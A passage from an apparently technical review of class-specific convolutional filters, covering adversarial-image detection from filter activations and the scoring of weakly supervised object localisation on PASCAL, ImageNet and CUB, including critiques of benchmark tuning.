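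Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the check to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. In 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and filter, most workers judged that the filter responded to something outside the object. There was at least one such filter in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five filters were judged this way. Most of the important filters responded to the object, but the exceptions can strongly affect accuracy. When Singla and Feizi added noise to different regions of images in the class "drake", noise on any background feature cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise on any feature of the bird cut it by less than 5%.

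Neither network had class-specific filters, so gated training might change these numbers. One filter that Singla and colleagues describe apparently responds to mountains. It responds to the object in pictures of valleys and volcanoes, but to the background in pictures of marmots and alpine ibexes. Gated training would discourage a filter that responds to so many classes, as it would the sofa filter. That pressure would not apply to a filter for a background that appears with only one class.

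### The most telling part of the object

A filter that responds to the cat and nothing else may still respond only to its face. The classifier needs just enough evidence to choose "cat", so once it has detected the face, detecting the tail adds little. Zhou and colleagues argue that average pooling encourages filters to cover more of the object, because every extra cell that responds raises the average. Max pooling keeps only the highest value in each map, so one distinctive part is enough. But even with average pooling, the incentive to cover more of the object weakens as the network grows confident, because the cross-entropy gradient shrinks. When the right class has a probability of 99%, the gradient on its score is only a hundredth of its largest possible size.

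Average pooling also biases class activation maps towards small parts. In an example from Bae and colleagues, one filter responds to a bird's head and another to its body, with similar peak activations. The head fills fewer cells, so its pooled activation is 2.5, against 9.9 for the body. Training compensates by giving the head filter a weight of 0.04 and the body filter a weight of 0.01, so that both add about 0.1 to the score. The class activation map uses the same weights without the pooling, so the head is about four times as bright as the body, and this would be true even if both filters were specific to birds.

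Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, give a more general account. At each position, the activations of all filters form a vector $F$, and the value of the class activation map is

$$M_c = \lVert w_c \rVert\, \lVert F \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $w_c$ is the vector of weights for the class and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Classification requires the average of $F$ over the whole picture to point in the direction of $w_c$, but it doesn't require this at each position. In their pictures of birds, the wings often produced strong activations that pointed in the wrong direction, and so they were missing from the map.

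Ideal class-specific filters would partly fix this. Suppose a bird has six filters of its own with equal positive weights, and all other filters are inactive or have zero weight. Activations can't be negative, so if only the bird's own filters respond at a position, $\cos\theta$ is at least $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41. Any strong response would then show up in the map. This only works if the wing activates the bird's own filters, and a class-specific filter is unlikely to respond to a wing that looks the same in many species.

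### Why filters of different classes might become orthogonal

Liang and colleagues' case for detection starts from the filters' weights. They define the correlation between two filters as the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are orthogonal (at right angles).

In their appendix, Liang and colleagues argue that gated training pushes the correlation between filters of different classes towards zero. For example, the features that the previous layer produces for pictures of cats span a space. A dog filter, which the gate blocks on these pictures, should respond to them as little as possible, so its weights should be nearly perpendicular to that space. A cat filter should respond strongly to them, so its weights should lie mostly within the space. The two filters are then nearly orthogonal.

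This argument supports less overlap between the filters of different classes rather than strict orthogonality. A filter can output zero on cats without being orthogonal to their features, because most designs replace negative totals with zero. If cats produce the features (1, 0), a dog filter with weights (−1, 1) gives −1, which becomes 0. Its cosine similarity with a cat filter of weights (1, 0) is −0.71, so the two are far from orthogonal. Pictures of cats also vary a lot, and their features may span nearly every direction, which would leave no useful dog filter orthogonal to all of them.

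The measurements fit this weaker version. Liang and colleagues trained an AlexNet and a ResNet-20 with gates fixed by hand. For each class, they picked the filters it activated most strongly, 25 in AlexNet and 6 in ResNet-20, and averaged the correlations between the filters of different classes. The average correlation was about half that in the standard networks.

Some of this drop may come from how Liang and colleagues picked the filters. In an ordinary network, the same filter can be among the strongest for two classes, and its correlation with itself is 1. With six filters per class, there are 36 pairs for every two classes, so each shared filter adds about 0.03 to their average. The average is a fair measure of how much the classes' active filters overlap, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but it can fall even if no two distinct filters become more orthogonal.

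Orthogonal filters can also respond to the same picture. For example, the features (1, 1) activate both of the orthogonal filters with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pooled activations more directly support the idea that different classes activate separate filters. When Liang and colleagues clustered these activations for a ResNet-20 with a fixed gate, the high values at each cluster's centre fell in nearly the same groups of filters that the gate assigned to the classes.

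### An attack on six filters

A small made-up network shows what an attack might do to such groups. It has two filters for each of three classes, "cat", "dog" and "bird", and every filter has weight 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. The table lists the pooled activations for a clean picture of a cat and for two attacks with "dog" as the target class.

| Picture | Cat filters | Dog filters | Bird filters | Prediction |
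|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 3, 3 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.1 | Cat, 99% |
| Attack just past the boundary | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.6, 1.6 | 0.1, 0.1 | Dog, 54% |
| Stronger attack | 0.1, 0.1 | 3, 3 | 0.2, 0.2 | Dog, 99% |

The first attack succeeds because the dog score of 3.2 is higher than the cat score of 3. But the cat filters are still half active, which would be unusual for an ordinary picture of a dog, and a detector could detect that. The stronger attack switches the cat filters off, so its activations look like those of a clean dog image, and no detector that uses only these six numbers can tell the two apart.

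The last layer alone can therefore be used to detect an attack only if the attack hasn't fully reproduced the activations of an ordinary member of the wrong class. Even this doesn't strictly require class-specific filters, because scores of 3.2 and 3 are suspiciously close in any network.

An attack can also be incomplete when the classifier is confident. If the cat filters fall to 0.1 but the dog filters reach only 1.6, the network gives "dog" 91%, because softmax depends on the differences between scores, not their size. *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016) reports such a pattern in a real network. Ordinary pictures had on average one class with a raw score above 20, while adversarial pictures had an average of 0.01 such classes, though softmax could turn their weaker top score into a probability above 90%.

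Stronger attacks come close to the last row of the table. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, trained two ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 until the features of each class's images clustered tightly around their average in the last layer before the scores. They then used PGD to make the networks classify images of each class as the next class on the list. Every attack succeeded, and the features of the attacked images moved almost exactly to the direction of the wrong class's average. Random noise of a similar size hardly disturbed the clusters.

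The match was not perfect, because the attacked pictures were more scattered than clean ones and their averages had uneven lengths. These differences may help explain the finding in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) that deviations from normal data were easiest to see in the deepest layers. But Su and colleagues measured the shift on training pictures, and clean test pictures don't cluster as tightly, so scatter alone may be a poor warning sign in practice.

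### Reading the earlier layers

Liang and colleagues' detector uses every convolutional layer, not only the last. Their reasoning comes from *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, by Wang, Su and colleagues. An attack changes the pixels only slightly, so the early layers should respond much as they did to the original picture. The prediction has changed, so the last layers must respond differently. If the early layers respond as they would to a cat and the late layers as they would to a dog, the picture is probably adversarial.

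To test this, Wang and colleagues worked out which filters of a trained VGG-16 mattered for each picture. They gave every filter in every layer a multiplier and adjusted the multipliers over 30 steps to bring as many as possible to zero without changing the prediction. Each picture gets its own multipliers, unlike in a class-specific gate, where each row applies to a whole class. When an attack turned a tabby cat into a "car wheel", the multipliers resembled those of the original picture in the early layers and those of real car wheels in the late layers. When the target was "tiger cat", this mismatch between early and late layers was hard to see, because the network uses many of the same filters for both kinds of cat.

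Su and colleagues found further evidence that early layers retain some information about an attacked picture's original class, though not enough to identify it reliably. They assigned each attacked picture to the class with the nearest average in an early layer, and about 40% of the assignments were correct. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and the full network classified none of the pictures correctly.

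*Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that attacks shift the distribution of features in early layers, where the features are not yet very class-specific, and that retraining those layers is enough to make a network robust. This is compatible with Su and colleagues' result, since a picture's features can shift and still lie nearest to the right class average. If attacks leave unusual features in the early layers, a detector can also detect the attacks from those features, without comparing the early class with the late one.

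The gate that makes filters class-specific acts only on the last convolutional layer. Training on the gated path can also change earlier layers, but it does not assign their filters to classes. If early features are enough to detect an attack, the gate adds little. If the detector relies on a mismatch between early and late features, class-specific filters make only the late features easier to interpret.

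Class-specific filters could still help in that half. Each decision in a random forest's trees usually compares one activation with a threshold. With ideal class-specific filters, one comparison can show that the last layer is responding as if to a dog, whereas with entangled filters the tree needs several comparisons and more training examples to learn them. Class-specific filters would be more convenient but would provide no new information, since any network's class scores already show what it has predicted.

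The toy case also suggests that attacks that stop near the boundary should be the easiest to detect. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the change small, tends to stop there, while PGD can go well past it. Yet Liang and colleagues' detector made the most errors on the Carlini–Wagner attack, possibly because smaller changes to the picture also affect the early layers less.

### Mixed activity without an attack

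Some ordinary pictures activate the filters of two classes. If a cat fills the left half of a photograph and a dog fills the right, each group of filters responds over only half the grid, so its pooled average falls from the usual 3 to about 1.5. These averages are almost the same as those for the attack just past the boundary. The maps before pooling would distinguish the two cases, because the cat and dog filters respond in different places in the photograph, whereas an attack on a lone cat could activate both groups on the same animal. Liang and colleagues' detector uses pooled activations, which don't record where the filters responded.

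Similar classes cause the same problem even when a picture contains only one object. Trucks and cars both have wheels and windows, so a truck may activate filters that belong mainly to cars. Liang and colleagues compared the average activations for each class in their CIFAR-10 network with the rows of its gate. For correctly classified pictures, the activations best matched the row of the correct class. For misclassified pictures, they often matched another row as well, particularly between cars and trucks and between ships and planes.

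Liang and colleagues think that filters shared between classes probably cause these mistakes. That network's gate allows almost no sharing, but without the gate at test time, a filter assigned only to cars can still respond to trucks.

To avoid flagging every such truck, a detector has to allow some activity in the car filters when the prediction is "truck". It will then miss some attacks that turn a car into a truck. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with tabby and tiger cats. Most of their untargeted attacks ended in a class similar to the original, so they tested their detector only on attacks with randomly chosen targets.

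## Localisation scored against object outlines

Liang and colleagues tested localisation on the birds, cats, dogs, cows, horses and sheep in PASCAL VOC 2010, a public collection of photographs with annotated objects. They cropped out each annotated animal, resized the crops to 128 by 128 pixels and randomly split them into 3,644 for training and 1,700 for testing. They then fine-tuned two ResNet-152s pretrained on ImageNet, one with the class-specific gate and one without, on the training crops.

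Both networks learned from class names alone. The animals' outlines, which mark which pixels belong to each animal, were used only to score the maps afterwards. An outline is a stricter test than a box because a box around a standing horse includes the grass between its legs, while a map that covers that grass loses points against the outline.

### Three maps, each with its own cut-off

A gradient map shows which pixels a filter is sensitive to. Liang and colleagues made one by calculating how much the filter's pooled activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. They scaled the result by its second moment, which reflects how large the gradients in that picture are, blurred it to merge scattered pixels into patches, and kept everything above 1.0. Because the calculation goes back to the pixels, the map isn't limited to the last layer's 4 by 4 grid.

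A single filter's activation map has only 16 cells and is stretched to the size of the picture. The cut-off here is the level that the top 30% of the filter's activations across all the test pictures exceed, so a filter can mark most of one picture and nothing in another.

The CAM combines the maps of all 2,048 filters, and its cut-off applies within each picture. The appendix describes the region as "the top 30% values" in the map, which probably means 30% of the pixels, or about five of the 16 cells. It could also mean all values within 30% of the map's maximum, in which case the region's size would vary.

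They drew each CAM for the animal's true class. In real use, the CAM would have to be drawn for the class the network predicted, which was wrong for about 15% of the test animals.

### The scores

Each map gets an IoU for each picture. The table gives the mean IoU and, for two of the maps, the share of pictures with an IoU of at least 0.3. Liang and colleagues call this share AP30, for "average precision", but it is a success rate, not the average precision used in object detection.

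| Map | Measure | Standard | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, one filter | Mean IoU | 0.2606 | 0.3035 |
| Activation map, one filter | Mean IoU | 0.3602 | 0.4289 |
| Activation map, one filter | IoU of 0.3 or better | 67.6% | 82.5% |
| CAM, all filters | Mean IoU | 0.3483 | 0.3694 |
| CAM, all filters | IoU of 0.3 or better | 68.5% | 73.0% |

The gated network scores higher in every row. Its mean IoU is 16% higher for gradient maps, 19% higher for single activation maps and 6% higher for CAMs. Liang and colleagues think the single-filter maps improve because a class-specific filter responds more to the relevant region and less to things like background. The CAM then improves because it is a weighted sum of these maps.

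The gain varied between animals. For cows, the CAM reached an IoU of 0.3 in 75.2% of pictures with the gated network and 66.2% with the standard one. For birds, the gated network did slightly worse, at 64.3% against 65.0%. These percentages fit 200 and 202 pictures out of 311, so the networks probably differed by only two pictures.

Because a single filter has no class of its own, Liang and colleagues scored every filter on all six animals and kept the result for the animal with the highest success rate. They define the totals for single filters as averages over all 2,048 filters, and the totals for the CAM as averages over the 1,700 pictures.

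The gradient-map scores may rest on far fewer filters than that, possibly one per class. Their success rates for birds and cows correspond to whole numbers of pictures. At an IoU of 0.2, the level reported for this map, they match 206 (gated) and 148 (standard) of 311 birds, and 128 and 117 of 145 cows. One filter per class would produce rates like these, but an average over many filters rarely would, and the activation maps' rates for the same two classes don't fit whole numbers. Using one filter per class would also save a lot of computation, since gradients for every filter on every test picture would take about 3.5 million backward passes through a 152-layer network. If the scores do come from one filter per class, they depend on how that filter was chosen, which the appendix doesn't explain.

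### A map that marks everything

A map that marks the entire crop has an IoU equal to $f$, the fraction of the crop that the animal fills. It therefore scores higher than the best result in the table whenever $f$ is above 0.43, and reaches an IoU of 0.3 whenever $f$ is at least 0.3.

Liang and colleagues don't report $f$, but Song, Huang and colleagues (2019) estimated it for PASCAL boxes in *Box-driven Class-wise Region Masking and Filling Rate Guided Loss*. They calculated how much of its bounding box each kind of object fills, to help train networks that outline objects. A sheep fills roughly 60%, a bus 80% and a bicycle 20%. For comparison, they also trained a network with a single rate of 0.6 for all classes.

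This is only a rough guide to the six animals. Song and colleagues used the 2012 edition of the collection and automatically generated outlines, which contain errors. Their examples include only one of the six, the sheep, and a bird with spread wings or a horse with long legs may well fill less of its box. Resizing the crop to a square doesn't change the proportion the animal fills, because it stretches the animal and the background equally.

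A mask that covers a random 30% of the pixels is another useful baseline. It shares an area of $0.3f$ with the animal, and together the two cover $0.3 + f - 0.3f$, so its expected score is about

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}} = \frac{0.3f}{0.3 + 0.7f}$$

The table compares the two baselines with the best score possible for a mask of this size. If the animal fills a fraction $f > 0.3$ of the crop, a perfectly placed mask lies entirely on the animal and scores $0.3/f$.

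| Share of the crop the animal fills | Whole crop | Random 30% | Best possible 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.43 |

If $f$ is about 0.6, marking the whole crop scores far above every map in the experiment. This assumes that the crops follow the boxes closely. The appendix doesn't mention a margin, but a margin of a tenth of the box's width and height on each side would make the crop's area 1.44 times the box's and lower $f$ from 0.6 to 0.42. Marking the whole crop would then score slightly below the gated network's single filters but still above both networks' CAMs.

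Comparing the CAM with the whole-crop baseline is a little unfair if "top 30%" means pixels, because the CAM then can't mark more than 30% of the crop. At $f = 0.6$, random placement would score 0.25 and perfect placement 0.50. The standard network's 0.35 and the gated network's 0.37 are both near the midpoint.

These scores are easier to picture as the share of marked pixels that lie on the animal. If every crop had $f = 0.6$ and the average IoU, the share would be 77% for the standard network and 81% for the gated one, compared with 60% for a random mask. At $f = 0.5$ the three figures would be 69%, 72% and 50%. So the CAMs of both networks locate the animal better than chance, and the gate raises the share by three or four percentage points.

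The success rate also has a low threshold. At $f = 0.6$, a mask covering 30% of the pixels reaches an IoU of 0.3 when 69% of its pixels are on the animal, which is not far above the 60% expected by chance.

A fixed patch in the middle of the crop would be a stronger baseline than random pixels. When a crop fits an animal closely, the middle is mostly animal and the corners are mostly background, so a central patch could score quite well without using the image. The CAMs might not beat it. Liang and colleagues compared the gated network only with the standard one.

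### Why one filter outscored the whole layer

The gated network's single filters have a mean IoU of 0.4289, against 0.3694 for its CAM. This may seem odd, since the CAM combines the maps of all those filters. The pattern is weaker in the standard network, where single filters score slightly higher than its CAM on mean IoU but slightly lower on the success rate.

The different cut-offs are a likely reason. The CAM probably marks 30% of every crop, which is too little for an animal that fills 60%. A single filter can mark much more than 30% of the area in one animal's crops, as long as it marks less in the crops of other animals.

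Suppose the test set has 100 crops of each of the six animals. With 16 cells per crop, that makes 9,600 cells, and the cut-off for each filter keeps the top 2,880. If a filter responds more strongly to every cell of a cat crop than to any cell of the other crops, all 1,600 cat cells pass the cut-off. The filter then marks the whole of every cat crop, and its IoU on cats is $f$, or about 0.6. A filter that responds equally to all six animals marks about 30% of each crop, and if the marked cells are in random places, its IoU is about 0.25.

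Neither filter's map contains any information about where the cat is in the crop. The first scores more than twice as high only because it is class-specific.

This affects the comparison between the two networks as well as the comparison with the CAM. Gated training is meant to make filters more class-specific, and a more class-specific filter will mark more of its own animal's crops under this rule. At $f = 0.6$, a randomly placed mask would have to cover 47% of the crop to match the standard network's 0.3602, and 60% to match the gated network's 0.4289. The filters presumably do better than random placement, so their masks could have been smaller. But a difference in mask size could explain the entire gap, even if gated training did not improve where the filters respond. Applying the cut-off within each picture, as for the CAM, would have removed the problem.

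Scoring each filter on the animal where it does best also raises the single-filter scores. If a filter has success rates of 50%, 55%, 60%, 60%, 65% and 70% on the six animals, its average is 60% but its score is 70%. Liang and colleagues chose the animal using the same test outlines they used for scoring. The CAM gets no such advantage, because every test picture counts towards its total.

Scoring each filter on its best animal helps both networks, but perhaps not equally. A class-specific filter's success rates should vary more between animals, and the highest of six widely spread numbers tends to be further above their average. The totals also depend on how many filters do best on an easy animal. In the gated network, the filters that did best on cows had a mean IoU of 0.4226 on cows, while those that did best on birds had only 0.3266 on birds. If gated training moved filters from birds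 to cows, the total would rise even if no filter improved on either animal.

The gradient maps avoid the problem with the cut-off because they are scaled within each picture. But if a filter's activation is zero everywhere in a picture, its gradient is zero too, and the map is blank. A filter that responds to nearly all cows will therefore get a higher average score than one that responds to half of them, even if the two are equally precise when they respond.

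### Differences besides the gate

The doubts about frozen layers and learning rates in the accuracy comparison apply to the localisation scores too. The gated network trained for about 93 of its 150 epochs at the gated path's much higher learning rate.

If the standard network kept to the lower rate throughout, its last filters probably stayed much closer to their ImageNet state, in which they were trained to distinguish 1,000 classes. Filters that adapt more fully to six animals might localise those animals better even without a gate. Liang and colleagues don't report the obvious control, a standard network with the same frozen layers and the same changes in learning rate.

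The crops also limit the experiment. Someone had already marked each animal's position before the network received the picture, so the hardest part of localisation was done. The network only had to separate the animal from the strips of background around it. The main theoretical advantage of class-specific filters is that a cat's map should leave out the sofa, but a close crop has already removed most of the sofa. The experiment therefore barely tests whether the gate provides this advantage, and the results may not carry over to the whole photographs used in standard benchmarks.

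Splitting the data by animal rather than by photograph is a smaller problem. One sheep can be in the training set and another from the same flock in the test set, so the test pictures are less new than they seem. The overlap should help both networks about equally.

For whole pictures, Liang and colleagues show only a few example CAMs, all from the smaller ResNet-20. The standard network's maps often spread beyond the object, while the gated network's fit it more closely. They give no scores for these pictures, so the examples only illustrate the claim.

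### The gap that remains

Of the three maps, the CAM gives the fairest comparison between the two networks. Both networks use the same cut-off within each picture, no one picks a favourable class for each filter, and if the cut-off is a share of pixels, the masks are also the same size. On the CAM, the gated network leads by 0.021 in mean IoU and by 4.5 percentage points in success rate, or about 76 of the 1,700 pictures.

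A gap of that size is unlikely to come from chance in the selection of test pictures. It could still come from chance in training, since two networks trained the same way also differ somewhat, and Liang and colleagues do not report the spread over repeated runs. The gated network's CAMs do seem to lie slightly more on the animals than the standard network's, but it is less clear that the gate is responsible, because training may have differed in other ways. The larger gap for single filters is weak evidence of better localisation, though one would expect it if the filters had become more class-specific.

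### Maps from part of a layer

Guo and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a standard ResNet-18, a gated one and one trained with their own method, PICNN. Grad-CAM is a variant of CAM that uses gradients to weight each filter's map. They used the same six animals, from a version of the collection called PASCAL VOC Part. Liang and colleagues also use that name for this experiment in their code.

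For each picture, Guo and colleagues drew one map from all the filters, one from the filters assigned to the animal's class and one from the remaining filters. With PICNN, the last two maps looked very different, as they should if filters are class-specific. The assigned filters sometimes covered more of a cat's body or a horse's head than the full set did, while the remaining filters mostly highlighted things like meadow and road.

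In the standard network, the three maps looked much the same, as expected when the "assigned" filters are a random part of an entangled layer. Selecting the filters most active on each animal would have been a harder test.

Guo and colleagues write that they "do not see a significant difference in STD and CSG", the standard and gated networks. This most likely means that the assigned and remaining filters gave similar maps within each network, since the remark comes straight after a comparison of those filters. It doesn't necessarily mean that the gated network's maps looked like the standard network's, so it doesn't directly contradict the small CAM gain in the earlier experiment.

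This result conflicts with the idea that the gate sorts filters by class, but perhaps only for this one network. The gated network that Guo and colleagues trained had a mutual information score of 0.148, below the standard network's 0.203 and PICNN's 0.246, so it may never have become class-specific. If so, its maps can't show how class-specific filters affect localisation. The PICNN maps are more relevant and look promising, but Guo and colleagues judged them by eye and didn't score them against the outlines.

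## Localisation on standard benchmarks without box labels

Most research on weakly supervised localisation uses whole photographs instead of crops, and boxes instead of outlines. The two most common datasets are ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. To test a network, researchers follow Zhou and colleagues in drawing a box around the part of its activation map above a cut-off. They count the box as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

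### What counts as a correct box

A map fails this test if it covers too little of the object. A box around a bird's head that fills 30% of the true box has an IoU of 0.3 and fails, while a box that contains the whole true box and is twice as large has an IoU of 0.5 and just passes. A box around the entire photograph therefore counts as correct whenever the object's true box fills at least half of the photograph.

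Choe and colleagues tested how well objects can be located without using the image. They gave every image the same map, with values highest at the centre and falling smoothly towards the edges, and chose the cut-off that produced the best boxes. These boxes were correct for 52.5% of ImageNet images and 59.7% of CUB images, which makes those figures a more suitable baseline than zero for any score on these benchmarks.

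The "GT-known" score (GT for ground truth) takes the map for the true class and judges only the box. The "top-1" score also requires the network's top class prediction to be correct, so it can improve without any change in the maps. In *Adversarial Complementary Learning for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2018) combined their localisation network with class predictions from a group of stronger classifiers. Their top-1 localisation error on ImageNet fell from 54.17% to 45.14%, a much larger improvement than their localisation method had brought.

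### ACoL: one map per class and two classifiers

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACoL, puts the linear layer before the pooling, which doesn't change the class scores. The linear layer then becomes a convolutional layer that outputs one map per class, and they show that these maps have the same mathematical form as class activation maps (CAMs). The network therefore produces its CAMs while it classifies, so they can be used in training.

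These maps are class-specific in a weaker sense than Liang and colleagues' filters. Each map is a weighted sum of 1,024 maps from the layer below, and ACoL does not prevent a filter in that layer from responding to both cats and cars.

ACoL uses the maps to make the network look beyond the most telling part of an object. Two classifiers share the same early layers. The first produces a map for the true class, and every position above a cut-off, say 60% of the maximum, is set to zero in the features that go to the second. If the first classifier has used a horse's head and hind legs, the second has to recognise the horse from what is left, such as its forelegs. The final map takes the higher of the two values at each position. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between classifiers and has nothing to do with adversarial examples.)

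With VGG-16, top-1 localisation error on ImageNet was 54.17%, compared with 57.20% for CAM. On CUB it was 54.08%, compared with 59.00% for CAM, but that CAM used GoogLeNet, so part of the difference may come from the network. Adding a third classifier did not significantly improve the results.

The choice of erasing cut-off affected the error as much as the choice of method. On ImageNet, the error was 62.62% with a cut-off of 0.5, well above that of plain CAM, and 54.17% with 0.6. Zhang and colleagues tested five cut-offs and reported the best result as their main one, using the same images to choose the cut-off and measure the error. They did the same on CUB, where the best cut-off was 0.7.

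### WILDCAT: several maps per class

*WILDCAT* (Durand, Mordan and colleagues, 2017) gives each class several maps, so that one might respond to a dog's head, for example, and another to its legs. The network averages each class's maps into one, then computes the class score from only the highest and lowest cells. With one cell of each kind and a weight of 0.7 on the lowest, a map with a maximum of 5 and a minimum of −2 gives a score of 5 − 0.7 × 2 = 3.6.

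On PASCAL VOC 2007, mean average precision for classification rose from 89.0% with one map per class to 92.5% with eight, then fell to 92.0% with sixteen. Durand and colleagues attribute the gain to easier training. They acknowledge that the extra maps can't make the model more expressive, because averaging several maps is equivalent to using one map with the averaged weights.

Because of the averaging, the maps of a class are also less likely to specialise in different parts than the dog example suggests. They all receive the same gradient, so two maps differ only because their weights started from different random values. The loss does not push one towards the head and another towards the legs. Durand and colleagues show maps that highlight different parts, but only in example pictures.

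WILDCAT measures localisation by taking the highest-scoring cell for each class and checking whether it falls on an object of that class, rather than by testing boxes on ImageNet or CUB. It scored 82.9% on PASCAL VOC 2012 and 53.4% on COCO, which has more crowded scenes. The best earlier methods in the paper's comparison scored 79.7% and 49.2%. One point on a dog's nose is enough for this score, so a high score is weak evidence that the method covers the whole dog. The segmentation test does measure coverage, and WILDCAT's mean IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 was 39.2%, or 43.7% after a standard step that sharpens the outlines. A more elaborate method from the same period reached 50.7%.

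### A subnetwork for each class

Both methods add class-specific maps on top of a network. In *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork*, Wang, Hu and Su (2019) instead took a trained network and, for each class, switched off as many filters as they could without losing the prediction for that class. They then computed the localisation map from the remaining filters.

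They tried six kinds of map on three networks, and the error on ImageNet fell in 16 of the 18 cases. These are some of the results:

| Network | Map | Error, full network | Error, subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Plain saliency | 48.01% | 44.21% |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 49.21% | 46.94% |
| ResNet-50 | Plain saliency | 49.20% | 41.64% |
| ResNet-50 | Guided backpropagation | 47.52% | 40.25% |
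| ResNet-50 | Deconvolution | 47.26% | 50.32% |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 42.63% | 45.14% |

(The original table labels both ResNet-50 columns "Subnet". The order of the columns for the other networks suggests that the first is the full network.)

Plain saliency, the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, gained most on ResNet-50, but it started from a very poor level there, with an error of 49.20% for the full network. If these errors count the box alone, as they seem to, that is worse than the 47.5% error of the bump in the middle of the picture. Someone who wanted the best boxes would compare the best map of each kind, and on that comparison the subnetworks lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points for AlexNet and VGG-16 and by 2.4 for ResNet-50.

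The increase for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 is the result most relevant to class-specific filters. ResNet-50 ends with average pooling and one linear layer, and Taha, Yang and colleagues point out in *A Generic Visualization Approach for Convolutional Neural Networks* that Grad-CAM is equivalent to CAM in such networks. So in the one case where the map was in effect an ordinary CAM, removing the filters that a class didn't need made the boxes for that class worse. Perhaps some of those filters helped the map to cover the object, though they were useless for telling classes apart. Wang and colleagues don't offer an explanation. A subnetwork also differs from a network trained to have class-specific filters, because its remaining filters can still respond to other classes.

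Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off for each map using 5,000 held-out training images. This required the true boxes for those images, but they did not use the test images.

### The gains under equal tuning

Between 2016 and 2019, the best published top-1 score rose from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet and from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB. Choe and colleagues argued that most of this progress was not real. The methods after CAM had extra settings, such as ACoL's erasing cut-off, and researchers had chosen their values by checking the results against box labels, sometimes those of the test set. Methods that were supposed to learn without box labels had therefore used them, and newer methods had more settings to tune.

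ACoL and a similar method that hides random patches of the training pictures spread the map over more of the object than CAM does. When the cut-off for drawing the box is fixed at 20% of the map's maximum, this gives a larger box, which often scores better. But lowering the cut-off also enlarges CAM's box, and at the best cut-off for each method, the boxes were about equally good.

Choe and colleagues therefore proposed two scores that don't depend on a cut-off chosen beforehand. MaxBoxAcc is the share of correct boxes at whichever cut-off works best for the method on the whole test set. PxAP (pixel average precision) is for pictures in which the object's outline is labelled. At each cut-off, precision is the share of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are marked. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose four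 pixels have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the first and third belong to the object. Marking only the first pixel gives a recall of 0.5 at a precision of 1, and marking the first three raises recall to 1 at a precision of 2/3, so PxAP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 0.83.

They also tuned every method on the same small set of images with boxes or outlines, trying 30 random combinations of settings for each. Averaged over three networks and three data sets, CAM scored 63.8%. The best of five later methods scored 0.2 points higher, and ACoL scored 0.9 points lower. With VGG-16 on ImageNet, CAM and ACoL both had a top-1 score of 45.5%. ACoL's published three-point lead disappeared because tuning improved CAM.

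If a few boxes are available for tuning, one could also train on them directly. Choe and colleagues trained a simple network as a few-shot baseline, which learned to mark the object from the boxed pictures alone. It beat CAM by a wide margin on CUB, where one or two boxes per species were enough. CUB contains only birds, so one box for each of its 200 species gives the network 200 examples of a bird. On ImageNet it needed eight to ten boxes per class.

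The longer version of the study, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), made the box score stricter by averaging it over IoU thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also evaluated each network at the end of training, because localisation scores fluctuate in early epochs and the best of them is partly luck. The table gives averages over three networks. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another, was the best of the later methods overall.

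| Method | ImageNet, boxes | CUB, outlines | OpenImages, outlines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump in the middle | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| ACoL | 61.2 | 65.3 | 56.3 | 60.8 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| Few-shot baseline | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |

No later method beat CAM on average. This makes the small CAM gain in Liang and colleagues' animal experiment harder to trust, because several papers had already reported differences of a few points between methods that disappeared once the baseline was given the same care as the newer methods.

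### Attempts to do without boxes altogether

*Geometry Constrained Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids the need for a cut-off by training a network, GC-Net, to output the position and size of a rectangle or ellipse instead of a map. A fixed classifier is then applied separately to the parts of the image inside and outside the shape. Training favours a small shape whose inside the classifier recognises and whose outside leaves it as uncertain as possible. Lu and colleagues reported large gains over earlier methods. Choe and colleagues obtained similar results on CUB, but on ImageNet GC-Net scored 9.9 points below CAM. The comparison slightly favours CAM, because the test boxes are used to choose its best cut-off and GC-Net has no cut-off to choose, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

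Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that someone with no boxes can't use even Choe and colleagues' tuning set, or find the best cut-off on the test set. When they chose the model by class labels and the cut-off from the image itself, localisation got significantly worse. Automatically generated boxes recovered most of the loss. Published scores, including those below, are therefore somewhat better than one would get in practice.

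### Pretrained transformers and image-text models

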